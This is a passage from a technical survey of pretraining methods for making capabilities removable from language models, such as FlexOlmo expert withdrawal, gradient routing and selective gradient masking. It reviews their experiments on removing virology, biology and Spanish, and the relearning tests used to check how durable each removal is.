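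Removing the expert for web pages left perplexity on web pages higher than if the model had never trained on them, even though the shared weights had learned from them. High perplexity just after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Only a relearning test could show how much the shared weights retained.

### FlexOlmo trains experts separately against a frozen anchor

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* for organizations, such as hospitals, that have useful data but cannot share it. Each data owner trains an expert on its own computers, shares only the weights, and can later withdraw the expert from the combined model.

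The process starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. A data owner copies the model's MLP layers, which gives each layer two experts. The owner then freezes everything in the public model, including the attention heads, and trains only the copy and its part of the router on the private data. The public expert stays active during this training, so the new expert learns to work alongside it. All owners train with the same frozen model, which lets their experts be combined later even though they never trained together.

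In a version with four experts, leaving out this step reduced the average score on 24 tasks from 46.7 to 38.8 and the math score from 51.5 to 19.3.

The router is a matrix with one row per expert. An expert's score is the dot product of its row and the token's vector. An owner's row starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents and then trains along with the expert. To build the combined model, the developer stacks the rows. Each owner's row was trained against the public expert's row but not against other owners' rows, so Shi and colleagues also lower the owners' scores with a bias term. The developer can then tune the router briefly on public text that resembles the private data.

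The full model combined the public expert with seven others, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit. Each of the seven trained on 50 billion tokens of data that stood in for a private collection. The model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them on each token.

Over 31 tasks, the combined model averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Math scores rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and code scores from 1.1 to 17.2. The best earlier method of combining separately trained models averaged 47.6. The gain over the public model is listed as 41 percent in the paper's abstract, but it is 24 percent when calculated from these averages. The combined model also does far more computation per token than the public one.

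Keeping the data separate moderately reduced performance. The four-expert version averaged 47.8 after router tuning, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5. However, the ordinary model needed about twice the training computation. With equal computation and half the data, it averaged 46.3.

### What withdrawal removes

To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes the expert trained on it and that expert's row of the router. The attention heads were never trained on that data, so the deletion is more complete than in DEMix. A small trace could remain if the developer tuned the router, because a classifier trained on the private data selects the public text for the tuning.

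Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the news expert. The model got worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This was a mild test, because the public model already scored 76.0 at writing news without any news articles in its training text, against 80.7 for the full model. Removing an expert removes what the owner's data added, but not capabilities the public model acquired from other text. Removing a virology expert would therefore leave any knowledge of virology already in the public model.

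An expert can also leak private text while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the math data and checked whether the models could continue the text almost word for word. The public model, which had never seen the data, did so for 0.1 percent of the documents. FlexOlmo did so for 0.7 percent, and a copy of the public model trained further on the math data did so for 1.6 percent.

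### Subject experts without separate training

Several projects have tried to make experts specialize by subject while the whole model trains together. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) adds a loss term that pushes the router to use different experts for different labeled domains. This also lowered the ordinary language-modeling loss in models of up to 15 billion parameters. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) found that a loss based on task labels sent each task mostly to one expert, with accuracy comparable to ordinary training.

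*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) groups tokens by document instead of by subject label, since the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject. The router averages its probabilities over the whole document, selects the experts with the highest averages as a pool, and sends each token only to experts in that pool. Pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of many sizes. The load-balancing term covers many documents at once, because balancing within a few documents would conflict with restricting each document to its pool.

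They trained a model with 128 experts per layer on a trillion tokens. It has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. When they grouped tokens by the experts they were routed to, the groups matched subjects such as health and US politics, whereas an ordinary model produced groups such as prepositions and proper names. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered the model's score on questions about that subject by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 points for the ordinary model. With all its experts, the new model matched the ordinary one on MMLU but scored slightly lower on grade-school math, at 12.0 percent against 13.9.

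These results show that a small group of experts is enough to handle a subject. Switching off that group would remove the subject only if the remaining experts could not handle it, but one expert in each layer is always active and learns from every document, including those on that subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off risky biomedical experts for some users and flagging answers that draw on unexpected experts, but they present both as future possibilities.

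### The cost of full separation

A DEMix expert benefits little from the other experts' training, so it has to learn basic language from its own domain. Gururangan and colleagues assumed that every domain has enough data for this, but a hazardous subject may make up a tiny part of the training text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) trained a DEMix model on children's stories, with separate experts for four of the 48 topics. On the main body of stories, it did only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 25 percent of its training. On the four topics, with their experts active, it did only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 18 percent.

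FlexOlmo reduces this problem by starting each expert as a copy of a trained model. But the experts still cannot learn from one another's data, and each adds about 4 billion parameters. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that this makes separate modules impractical when a developer might have to remove any one of millions of sources.

Sorting whole documents by subject is also somewhat arbitrary. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) used languages with different scripts as its domains, which are about as easy to tell apart as domains can be. But digits, punctuation and names appeared in all of them, and the study let the router place those tokens freely.

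Missing labels are a more serious problem for removal. If a virology paper appears on an ordinary web page, DEMix trains the web expert on it, and deleting the medical expert leaves that knowledge in the web expert. In FlexOlmo, the same page would be used to train the public model, which no owner can withdraw. Data filtering has this weakness too. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabeled and treated it as general text, filtered models did as well on the forget data as an ordinary model that had completed 85 percent of its training.

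In DEMix, a document's label determines both which expert processes it and which expert learns from it. As Cloud and colleagues point out, gradient routing separates these two choices, and it can direct learning to individual neurons or parameters in a model without experts.

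## Gradient routing sends chosen data to chosen weights

In October 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which lets a developer choose which parts of a network can learn from each piece of training data. Current work on removable capabilities largely builds on this proposal. Cloud later worked with Roland and colleagues to develop a version that can handle several risky subjects in one model.

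Cloud and colleagues point out that PackNet is a special case of gradient routing, since it prunes some weights and then routes the next task's gradients to them. Unlike PackNet, gradient routing does not need the data sorted by task.

### Masking the backward pass

The backward pass handles one connection at a time. Suppose a neuron's output $v$ feeds several later units. A small change in $v$ affects the loss through each of them. For each unit $u$, ordinary training multiplies how much the loss depends on $u$ by how much $u$ depends on $v$, and then adds up the results. Gradient routing gives every connection an extra factor, $\alpha$, which can differ from one data point to the next. For data point $z_i$, the routed derivative is

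$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\; \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\; \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

where the children of $v$ are the units it feeds directly. The tilde marks derivatives that include the extra factors. The calculation starts with a value of 1 at the loss itself.

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose two connections contribute 3 and 2 to the gradient, for a total of 5. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 on the second connection removes its contribution and leaves 3. A value between 0 and 1 shrinks the contribution, and a negative value reverses it, so the weights behind the connection move in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

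Choosing a separate factor for every connection and every data point would take far too much memory. Cloud and colleagues therefore apply masks to the outputs of only a few layers and use the same mask for a whole class of data, such as all retain data. The masks add negligible computation compared with the network's matrix multiplications.

The code is short because deep-learning software already has a stop-gradient operation. This operation passes a number forward unchanged, but the backward pass treats the number as a constant. If $a$ is a neuron's output and $m$ is its mask, the code replaces $a$ with

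$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

The two terms always add up to $a$, so the mask doesn't change the network's prediction in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the first term, so it is multiplied by $m$. When $m$ is 0, the neuron still affects the prediction, but the weights that feed into it receive no gradient through it.

Shilov and colleagues note that masking a neuron's output does not fully freeze the neuron, because the weights that carry its output back to the residual stream come after the mask and still learn from the routed data. Attention heads and embeddings can also learn from this data through connections that have no mask. Deleting the chosen region therefore may not remove everything the network learned from the forget data.

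### Splitting an autoencoder between two sets of digits

The first experiment used the kind of image autoencoder that had shown how entangled handwritten digits are. An encoder compressed each image into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the image from them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the bottom 16. They also added two penalties to the loss. The more important one pushed the 32 numbers toward zero, which discouraged either half from storing more information than necessary.

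To check the split, they trained two extra decoders, called certificates, each of which received only one half of the code. Training the certificates did not change the encoder. If the main decoder can rebuild a digit but the certificate for the bottom half cannot, the bottom half probably lacks the information needed to rebuild it.

The table shows the average error per pixel of the bottom-half certificate under several kinds of training.

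| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Only images of 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only images of 5–9, with a penalty on the code's size | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the certificate reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same blur for every image of 0 to 4. Routing alone did not separate the two sets of digits, since the certificate did equally badly on both. When each set had its own main decoder, the certificate did equally well on both with routing alone.

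The last two rows show that data filtering, which left out the images of 0 to 4, was not enough on its own to separate the digits. Adding the penalty to filtering came close to the result with routing, so the penalty accounts for much of the separation. Unlike filtering, routing produced a model that could still rebuild all ten digits from its full code.

Cloud and colleagues call this split unnatural for the network and say it needed heavy penalties and carefully chosen settings. A similar experiment with an image classifier also separated two sets of 50 kinds of object, but accuracy dropped significantly. They attribute the drop to the routing, not the penalty.

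### One dimension for California

The second experiment trained a Transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web text. Whenever the next token was "California", the researchers masked the gradient at the outputs of layers 6 to 18 for every dimension of the residual stream except the first. In those layers, that token could update only the weights that write to the first dimension. All other tokens trained the model normally.

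Afterward, the researchers looked for the tokens whose output vectors lined up best with this dimension. The model uses these vectors to score each possible next token from the final residual stream. "California" came first, and the top ten also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the researchers had routed. The top 300 included "Yosemite", "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", along with some tokens that have no obvious connection to California, such as "villain".

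Words for similar things tend to have similar output vectors in any language model, so some of this clustering would probably occur without any routing of related ideas. The researchers ran a more direct test by changing the dimension while the model wrote. When they subtracted 30 from it after layer 10, four of five samples mentioned California, compared with none of five before. Developers normally have to search a trained model for a direction that steers it like this, but here the researchers had chosen the location before training.

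### Expand, Route, Ablate

Steering a model toward a subject doesn't show that the subject can be removed. Cloud and colleagues developed a three-step removal procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They tested it most thoroughly using a 28-million-parameter Transformer and 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about 20 percent of the total.

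- **Expand.** They added 64 new neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
- **Route.** They trained the whole model from scratch. Retain stories updated every weight as usual. On tokens typical of forget stories, the new neurons learned normally, but the gradient at the original neurons in those five layers was multiplied by a smaller factor.
- **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons and repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

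The factor depended on how strongly a token was associated with the forget stories. "Tree" never appeared in the retain stories and got a factor of −0.75, which trained the original neurons away from predicting it. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, so its factor works out to roughly 0.27. "Water" was more common in retain stories, so it trained the original neurons almost normally.

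The researchers then hid some of the labels and treated each unlabeled forget story as retain data. They compared ERA with three alternatives:

- Data filtering trained a new model without the labeled forget stories.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a post-hoc method, trained a finished model to produce random activations on forget stories while keeping its usual activations on others.
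- A DEMix model had one expert for labeled forget stories and one for everything else, and the researchers deleted the first after training.

When any labels were missing, ERA raised the loss on forget stories more than the alternatives did, both right after removal and after a relearning test on 64 forget stories. A later forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives approximate readings of the paper's graph. With half the forget stories labeled, loss rose by about 0.5 with ERA and 0.3 with filtering. With a quarter labeled, it rose by about 0.25 with ERA and 0.15 with filtering.

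When any forget stories were unlabeled, removing DEMix's forget expert improved the model's predictions of forget stories instead of worsening them. The other expert had learned from the unlabeled stories.

With complete labels, filtering resisted relearning best. RMU produced the highest forget loss at first, but the relearning test undid most of the increase. ERA resisted relearning about as well as RMU after adjusting for ERA's general damage to the model. Using RMU after ERA worked better than either alone.

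When the researchers ran the procedure without routing, deleting the extra neurons had a negligible effect, so deletion alone could not explain ERA's result. ERA also trains the original neurons away from words such as "tree", so the high loss might have come from the model avoiding those words rather than from missing knowledge. Early measurements did not support this explanation. Compared with a model that never saw the forget stories, ERA models had a higher loss on unrouted tokens and a lower loss on routed tokens.

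The stories that the models wrote suggest that some of the ERA model's high forget loss came from damaged language, and that the model may have kept some associations with trees. When asked to continue a story about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fluently about Bob, who goes to a store to buy thread. The ERA model wrote about squirrels on a branch, but in broken sentences. It also made mistakes in a story about a kind girl, which had nothing to do with trees. These are only a few samples, and they came from models that trained on more stories than the models in the main test did.

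### Twenty tokens related to virology

The fourth experiment applied the procedure to a Transformer with 700 million parameters. The model trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of a collection of hazardous biology texts that researchers use to test unlearning. Cloud and colleagues labeled just 20 tokens, including "virus", "COVID", "genome" and "vaccine". They routed these tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, with a factor of practically zero for the other neurons in those layers.

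After training, the researchers deleted the 80 neurons in each layer. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 steps on two of the hazardous texts. The table gives the loss at each stage. For the final stage, the biology loss is the lowest reached during those 20 steps.

| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After retraining |
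|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General educational text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion alone raised the loss more on general text (by 1.939) than on hazardous biology (by 1.687). The effect became selective only after retraining, which left the loss 0.182 above its original value on hazardous biology but only 0.032 above it on general text. These are perplexity increases of about 20 and 3 percent.

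Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result. The biology loss still rose by 0.171, so the deletion affected much more than the model's ability to produce those words. This is the experiment's best evidence that a few labels can localize a broader subject.

The comparison between the two kinds of text is weaker than it looks, because the model was retrained on 4,096 passages of general text but only two hazardous ones, used repeatedly. It would probably have recovered better on general text even if the deletion had removed both equally. In a later check, the researchers retrained the model on its original training mixture, which included some of the hazardous texts. The loss on general text returned almost to its old level, while the loss on hazardous biology stayed about 0.1 above its own. The deletion was therefore still somewhat selective, but less so than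 it first appeared.

The experiment also had no filtered model of the same size for comparison, so it is hard to know how much virology the remaining weights had learned.

### Absorption

A developer with labels good enough for routing could use them to filter the data instead. Cloud and colleagues argue for routing because of absorption, the tendency of unlabeled examples to be learned where similar labeled ones already were. They think absorption happens in three steps. Routing a few examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider subject. Those features are also active on related unlabeled text and help to predict it. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, which puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

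A network with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose its output is $w_1 + w_2$, the correct answer is always 1, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

Both weights have the same gradient, $w_1 + w_2 - 1$, so ordinary training moves them by equal amounts. Starting from zero, they both end at 0.5. Deleting $w_1$ would leave half of the answer in the network.

Now suppose the developer first routes labeled examples to $w_1$ until it reaches 0.8. The output is then only 0.2 too low. Training on unlabeled examples adds 0.1 to each weight, so they end at 0.9 and 0.1. Deleting $w_1$ leaves an output of 0.1.

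Filtering would discard the labeled examples and keep the unlabeled ones. Both weights would again end at 0.5 and together give the full answer. The developer would have no reason to delete either weight, so the filtered model would keep the full behavior.

DEMix can't benefit from absorption, because an unlabeled forget story never uses the forget expert. In the two-weight network, the output on unlabeled examples is just $w_2$. The error on those examples therefore starts at 1 however much $w_1$ has learned, and $w_2$ has to learn the full answer. Cloud and colleagues give the same explanation for DEMix's poor results with missing labels.

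The order of training matters in this example. If labeled and unlabeled examples arrive together in equal numbers, all of them update $w_1$ but only half update $w_2$, so the weights end at 0.67 and 0.33. Deleting $w_1$ would then leave a third of the answer. Applying a negative factor to the labeled examples' updates to $w_2$ can reduce this remainder. With a factor of −0.75, which ERA used for the word "tree", the weights end at 0.89 and 0.11.

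This example only illustrates the idea, because it assumes that labeled and unlabeled examples need the same feature, that either weight can supply it equally well, and that nothing else depends on these weights. In a real model, the original neurons are also used to predict everything else, so pushing them away from "tree" could damage those other predictions.

The story experiment is the strongest evidence for absorption, because ERA and filtering used the same incomplete labels and ERA had the higher forget loss. General damage could explain some of the difference, since ERA also made the model worse at retain stories. The results for the virology and California tokens also fit the explanation, and so does an experiment in which an agent learned to move around a small grid with few labels. But none of these experiments tracked the three steps as they happened, and Cloud and colleagues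 say it is still an open question how networks learn under gradient routing.

Others have since treated absorption as the method's main attraction. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes routing as robust even when 40 to 50 percent of the labels are missing. For a given subject, this presumably depends on how closely the unlabeled examples resemble the labeled ones. For example, a label on "influenza" may help capture text about other viruses, but there is less reason to expect it to capture laboratory techniques described in different words.

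### The cost of routing

ERA damaged performance on retain data, and the damage grew with the amount of data the researchers routed. In an early version of the story experiment, the loss on retain stories was 1.67, compared with 1.59 for ordinary training. The gap was negligible when forget stories made up 5 percent of the data or less. This is encouraging for hazardous subjects that make up a tiny part of the training text, but the models were very small.

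The results also depended heavily on settings that a developer has to choose: which tokens to route, how many neurons to reserve, which layers to put them in and how strongly to mask the others. Cloud and colleagues say they needed careful tuning to localize the forget data without a large loss of performance, and that this might be too expensive for bigger models. Deleting the parameters that data was routed to caused more damage when they were attention heads than when they were MLP neurons. The language experiments also routed data one token at a time, so the word "virus" got the same treatment in a news report as in a laboratory protocol.

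Better settings would not remove entanglement. A cybersecurity researcher and a hacker, for example, need many of the same skills. Cloud and colleagues suggest localizing the tendency to use those skills for hacking, which they expect to be easier than localizing the skills themselves. But after the deletion, another part of the network may have to take over in situations that the deleted part used to handle, and it may do so badly. Further training could fix this, but it could also bring the tendency back.

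The researchers think that if the approach fails, the most likely reason is that useful structure lowers performance too much for it to compete with ordinary training. Their follow-up plan, *Selective modularity: a research agenda*, also says that the kinds of structure that would make a model safer may carry too large a penalty to be practical.

Readers of *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* disagreed about how much this matters. The post favors routing because of absorption, if the reserved region is big enough. It adds that a developer who wants a model for every combination of 16 risky subjects would have to train 65,536 models with filtering, but with routing could in principle train one and delete different regions from it.

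In a reply, Sanderson argued that leading AI companies will mostly care about performance, where filtering has the advantage. Judging by the virology results, he also thought that routing with partial labels was still well behind careful filtering at resisting relearning. With nearly complete labels, the two methods might resist relearning about equally well, but companies would then choose based on performance, which would probably favor filtering. Sanderson saw the main benefit of routing as practical, since a developer can often label some but not all of the hazardous data.

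Another reply to the post raised the concern that the reserved neurons pass gradients back to earlier layers, which might learn the dangerous material themselves and keep it after the deletion. It suggested stopping the gradient just behind the reserved neurons. That would block one path by which earlier layers could learn the material, but those layers would also no longer learn to supply the reserved neurons with useful information, which could make the neurons worse at storing the subject.

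The exchange suggests that, at least in small models, filtering works better when labels are nearly complete and routing does better on forget loss when many are missing. It does not settle whether the drop in performance from routing is acceptable. Shilov and colleagues later measured that drop while removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. With the original form of gradient routing, the fully trained model had about the same forget and retain losses as a lightly filtered model 20 percent of the way through training. Routing struck a similar balance between forgetting and retaining to the filter, but needed far more computation to reach the same losses.

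## Selective gradient masking removes biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking (SGTM) to reduce the leakage and performance loss of gradient routing. Like gradient routing, SGTM reserves part of the network for later deletion, but it applies the masks at a different point in the calculation. In December 2025 the researchers reported removing Spanish from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

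### Three rules for training

SGTM divides the network into forget parameters and retain parameters. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, the forget parameters belong to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They include the weights that lead into these heads and neurons and the weights that carry their outputs back to the residual stream. All other parameters are retain parameters. The label on a piece of text determines how the model trains on it.

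| Training text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget data | Uses the whole network | Forget parameters |
| Labeled retain data | Sets the forget parameters to zero | Retain parameters |
| Unlabeled data | Uses the whole network | All parameters |

Labeled biology articles therefore never train the parameters that remain after the deletion. Setting the forget parameters to zero on retain data trains the rest of the network to work without them. Unlabeled text trains the model normally, so removing any biology in it depends on absorption.

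On labeled forget data, SGTM calculates the whole gradient as in ordinary training, then sets the entries for the retain parameters to zero. The original method applies its masks partway through the backward pass, which also changes the gradients of weights in earlier layers.

A reserved neuron in an early layer can affect the prediction directly through the residual stream and indirectly through general neurons in a later layer. To stop a virology paper from training the general neurons, the original method blocks the gradient at their outputs. This also blocks the gradient that would pass through them to the reserved neuron, which then learns as if the general neurons did not respond to it. With SGTM, the reserved neuron learns from its full effect on the prediction, and the general neurons still learn nothing from the paper.

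SGTM also masks the layers and output weights that forget data can train in the original method. When Shilov and colleagues let biology articles train the output weights of the Wikipedia model, its loss on other subjects improved. But the trade-off between forgetting biology and retaining other knowledge was worse than with full SGTM, or even with data filtering.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

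For the language test, the researchers used 466 million tokens of simple English children's stories and had a language model translate them into Spanish, which added 718 million tokens. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on both languages, with Spanish as the forget data. Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide an exact share of the labels and observe the effect.

When 1 percent of the Spanish stories were unlabeled, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than data filtering or the original gradient routing at any given English loss. Its final Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model never trained on Spanish. Its final English loss was slightly higher than the filtered model's, and about the same as the filtered model's loss 80 percent of the way through training.

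Shilov and colleagues then varied how much of the Spanish was labeled and how much English was mislabeled as Spanish. SGTM's advantage over filtering in forgetting was largest when 40 to 80 percent of the Spanish was labeled. Filtering could match it only when all of the Spanish was labeled. SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering under most conditions, especially when the labels were accurate. Cloud and colleagues found a similar pattern with the original method. Two languages are probably much easier to separate than virology and medicine, so this test is closer to a best case.

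### Measuring leakage

A model trained with SGTM still sees every unlabeled Spanish story, and some of what it learns may end up in the retain parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this by finding how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve from Spanish tokens to Spanish loss. Leakage is then

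$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish loss equaled that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

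For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, larger ones leaked less at every level of missing labels, even though they reserved a smaller share of their parameters because the researchers kept the number of reserved heads and neurons per layer fixed. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, where the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If that number also stays roughly constant for hazardous text, larger models will need more accurate filters.

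However, the trend covers only very small models, and leakage is an indirect measure. It is based on the model's loss on Spanish text, so any damage from the deletion that raises this loss makes the leakage look smaller. The researchers corrected for such damage in their other tests but not in this one, so the true leakage could be somewhat higher than 0.007.

### Gradient evidence for absorption

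Low leakage suggests that the forget parameters absorb most of the unlabeled Spanish. To check this directly, Shilov and colleagues took a bilingual model trained with complete labels and gave it new stories without masks. They calculated how strongly each story would update the forget parameters and the retain parameters. Because one set is much larger than the other, they divided the size of each gradient by the size of the parameters it would change.

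Spanish stories mainly updated the forget parameters, and English stories mainly updated the retain parameters. The forget parameters also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. Absorption predicts both results for unlabeled text.

However, unlabeled Spanish and English produced updates of similar size in the retain parameters, so it is not obvious why these parameters learn so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. A Spanish story might mostly adjust features that the model uses to follow a plot in either language. The researchers did not test this explanation. They also measured a finished model, so the result does not show that absorption takes place during training with missing labels.

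### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They assigned each article to the topic that Wikipedia's classifier scored highest. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the tokens and served as labeled forget data. The researchers labeled a random tenth of the other articles as retain data and treated the rest as unlabeled.

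The researchers added no artificial labeling errors this time, because the topic labels were already imperfect. An article about a drug or a forest can contain biology even though the classifier puts it under medicine or the environment.

The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so with filtering, more of the training was on the remaining subjects.

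Losses are hard to compare directly, because each further reduction takes more computation than the last. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted the curve

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $C$ is the amount of training computation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each group of subjects. The curve converts any loss into the computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. A compute penalty of 5 percent means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5 percent less computation. A good method has a high penalty on biology and low penalties elsewhere.

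| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, and its penalty on related subjects fell between those of the weak and strict filters. The SGTM model apparently kept some knowledge from medical and chemistry articles that strict filtering discards, but learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did. At any given loss on general subjects, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter. The results were similar when the researchers removed articles on the military and warfare instead of biology.

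SGTM did worst on general subjects, where Shilov and colleagues report a penalty of 5 percent in one place and 6 percent in another. The filtered models have negative penalties on these subjects because they trained on more general articles than the ordinary model did.

The difference between 95 and 99 percent on biology is less certain than it looks, because 99 percent is outside the range that the researchers measured. A 99 percent penalty corresponds to 1 percent of the largest model's training computation, but the smallest model used to fit the curve had about 1.8 percent.

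### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning all the parameters on an equal mix of biology and other articles. Each step used 260,000 tokens of biology. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology, to reach the ordinary model's biology loss. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, and the model treated with RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles activations on forget data, needed 50.

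These numbers are useful for comparing the methods, but they depend heavily on the attack. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for models with up to 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers using the learning rate that worked best for the attacker. The filtered models reached the medical loss of an unfiltered model after only about 100,000 tokens. This is a reason not to treat 92 million tokens as the amount an attacker would need, though it doesn't show that Shilov and colleagues used a weak attack, because the subject and data were different.

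Slow relearning is also imperfect evidence that knowledge is absent. While training some filtered models, Glarou and Jaggi added occasional steps that worsened the models' predictions of medical text. The largest such model needed 20 times as many tokens to recover as one of the same size with filtering alone. It might have contained less medical knowledge or only have been harder to teach. Glarou and Jaggi leave that question, and a comparison with SGTM, to future work.

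### Removal or general damage

Deleting part of a network can raise its biology loss by damaging the network. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) treats any loss on the data to be forgotten above that of a filtered model as a sign of damage rather than removal. By that standard, SGTM's higher biology loss would be a sign of damage. But neither Wikipedia filter removed all the biology, so a model could have a higher biology loss than the filtered models without being damaged. The loss of a model trained on no biology is unknown.

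Shilov and colleagues made several checks. A network that has lost some of its neurons may give certain words absurdly low probabilities, which inflates the loss. To correct for this, they trained one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The number raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount everywhere. They chose the numbers to minimize

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

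and did the same for the filtered models. This calibration can make "species" more likely in general, but it can't teach the model when to use the word. SGTM still had the highest biology loss afterward, so a few suppressed words cannot explain the result.

The researchers also looked at the loss on each token of the biology articles. SGTM's high average loss came from many tokens becoming moderately harder to predict, not from a few extreme values. This fits a broad removal of biology knowledge, but a damaged network could show the same pattern.

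SGTM's penalty was 5 percent on general subjects and 99 percent on biology, which is better evidence that it did not damage every subject equally. Damage limited to the sciences is harder to rule out, because SGTM's penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38 percent, compared with 7 percent for the weak filter.

Slightly worse general performance could also have made the SGTM model slower to relearn. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the relearning test with partly trained filtered models. They stopped training the weakly filtered model after 8,500 of its 9,689 steps and the strictly filtered one after 8,000, when their general losses were close to the SGTM model's.

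In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss started higher, fell faster at first, and then followed the same curve. It was higher than the strictly filtered model's loss for only about the first 100 steps. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially, but that much of it was slow to return. The lasting part of the removal therefore looks roughly equal to what weak filtering achieves, which is a more modest result than the tie with strict filtering at 350 steps.

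Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on Wikipedia in nearly the same way, using SGTM for between 0 and 100 percent of the steps. The more they used SGTM, the easier it was to distinguish the models' internal representations of biology articles from those of other articles. Because they never deleted the forget parameters, this result is evidence that SGTM does more than damage a model.

They then applied three post-hoc unlearning methods to each model and compared how much this harmed other subjects when biology loss rose by the same amount. With two of the methods, the models with the most SGTM training suffered about a quarter as much harm as the ordinary model. With the third, the difference was small and within the margin of error. Models trained with more SGTM may have started with less biology to remove, which could explain some of the benefit.

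In the same experiment, articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also became somewhat easier to distinguish from the remaining articles, although SGTM treated both groups alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the forget parameters had absorbed the unlabeled biology in the first group.

These results don't show that SGTM would remove a dangerous capability. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge. Wikipedia's biology articles are also benign, and they probably make up a larger share of Wikipedia than hazardous texts do of a typical training set. Even if removal also worked in a larger model, a user could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

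### What the model knows before the deletion

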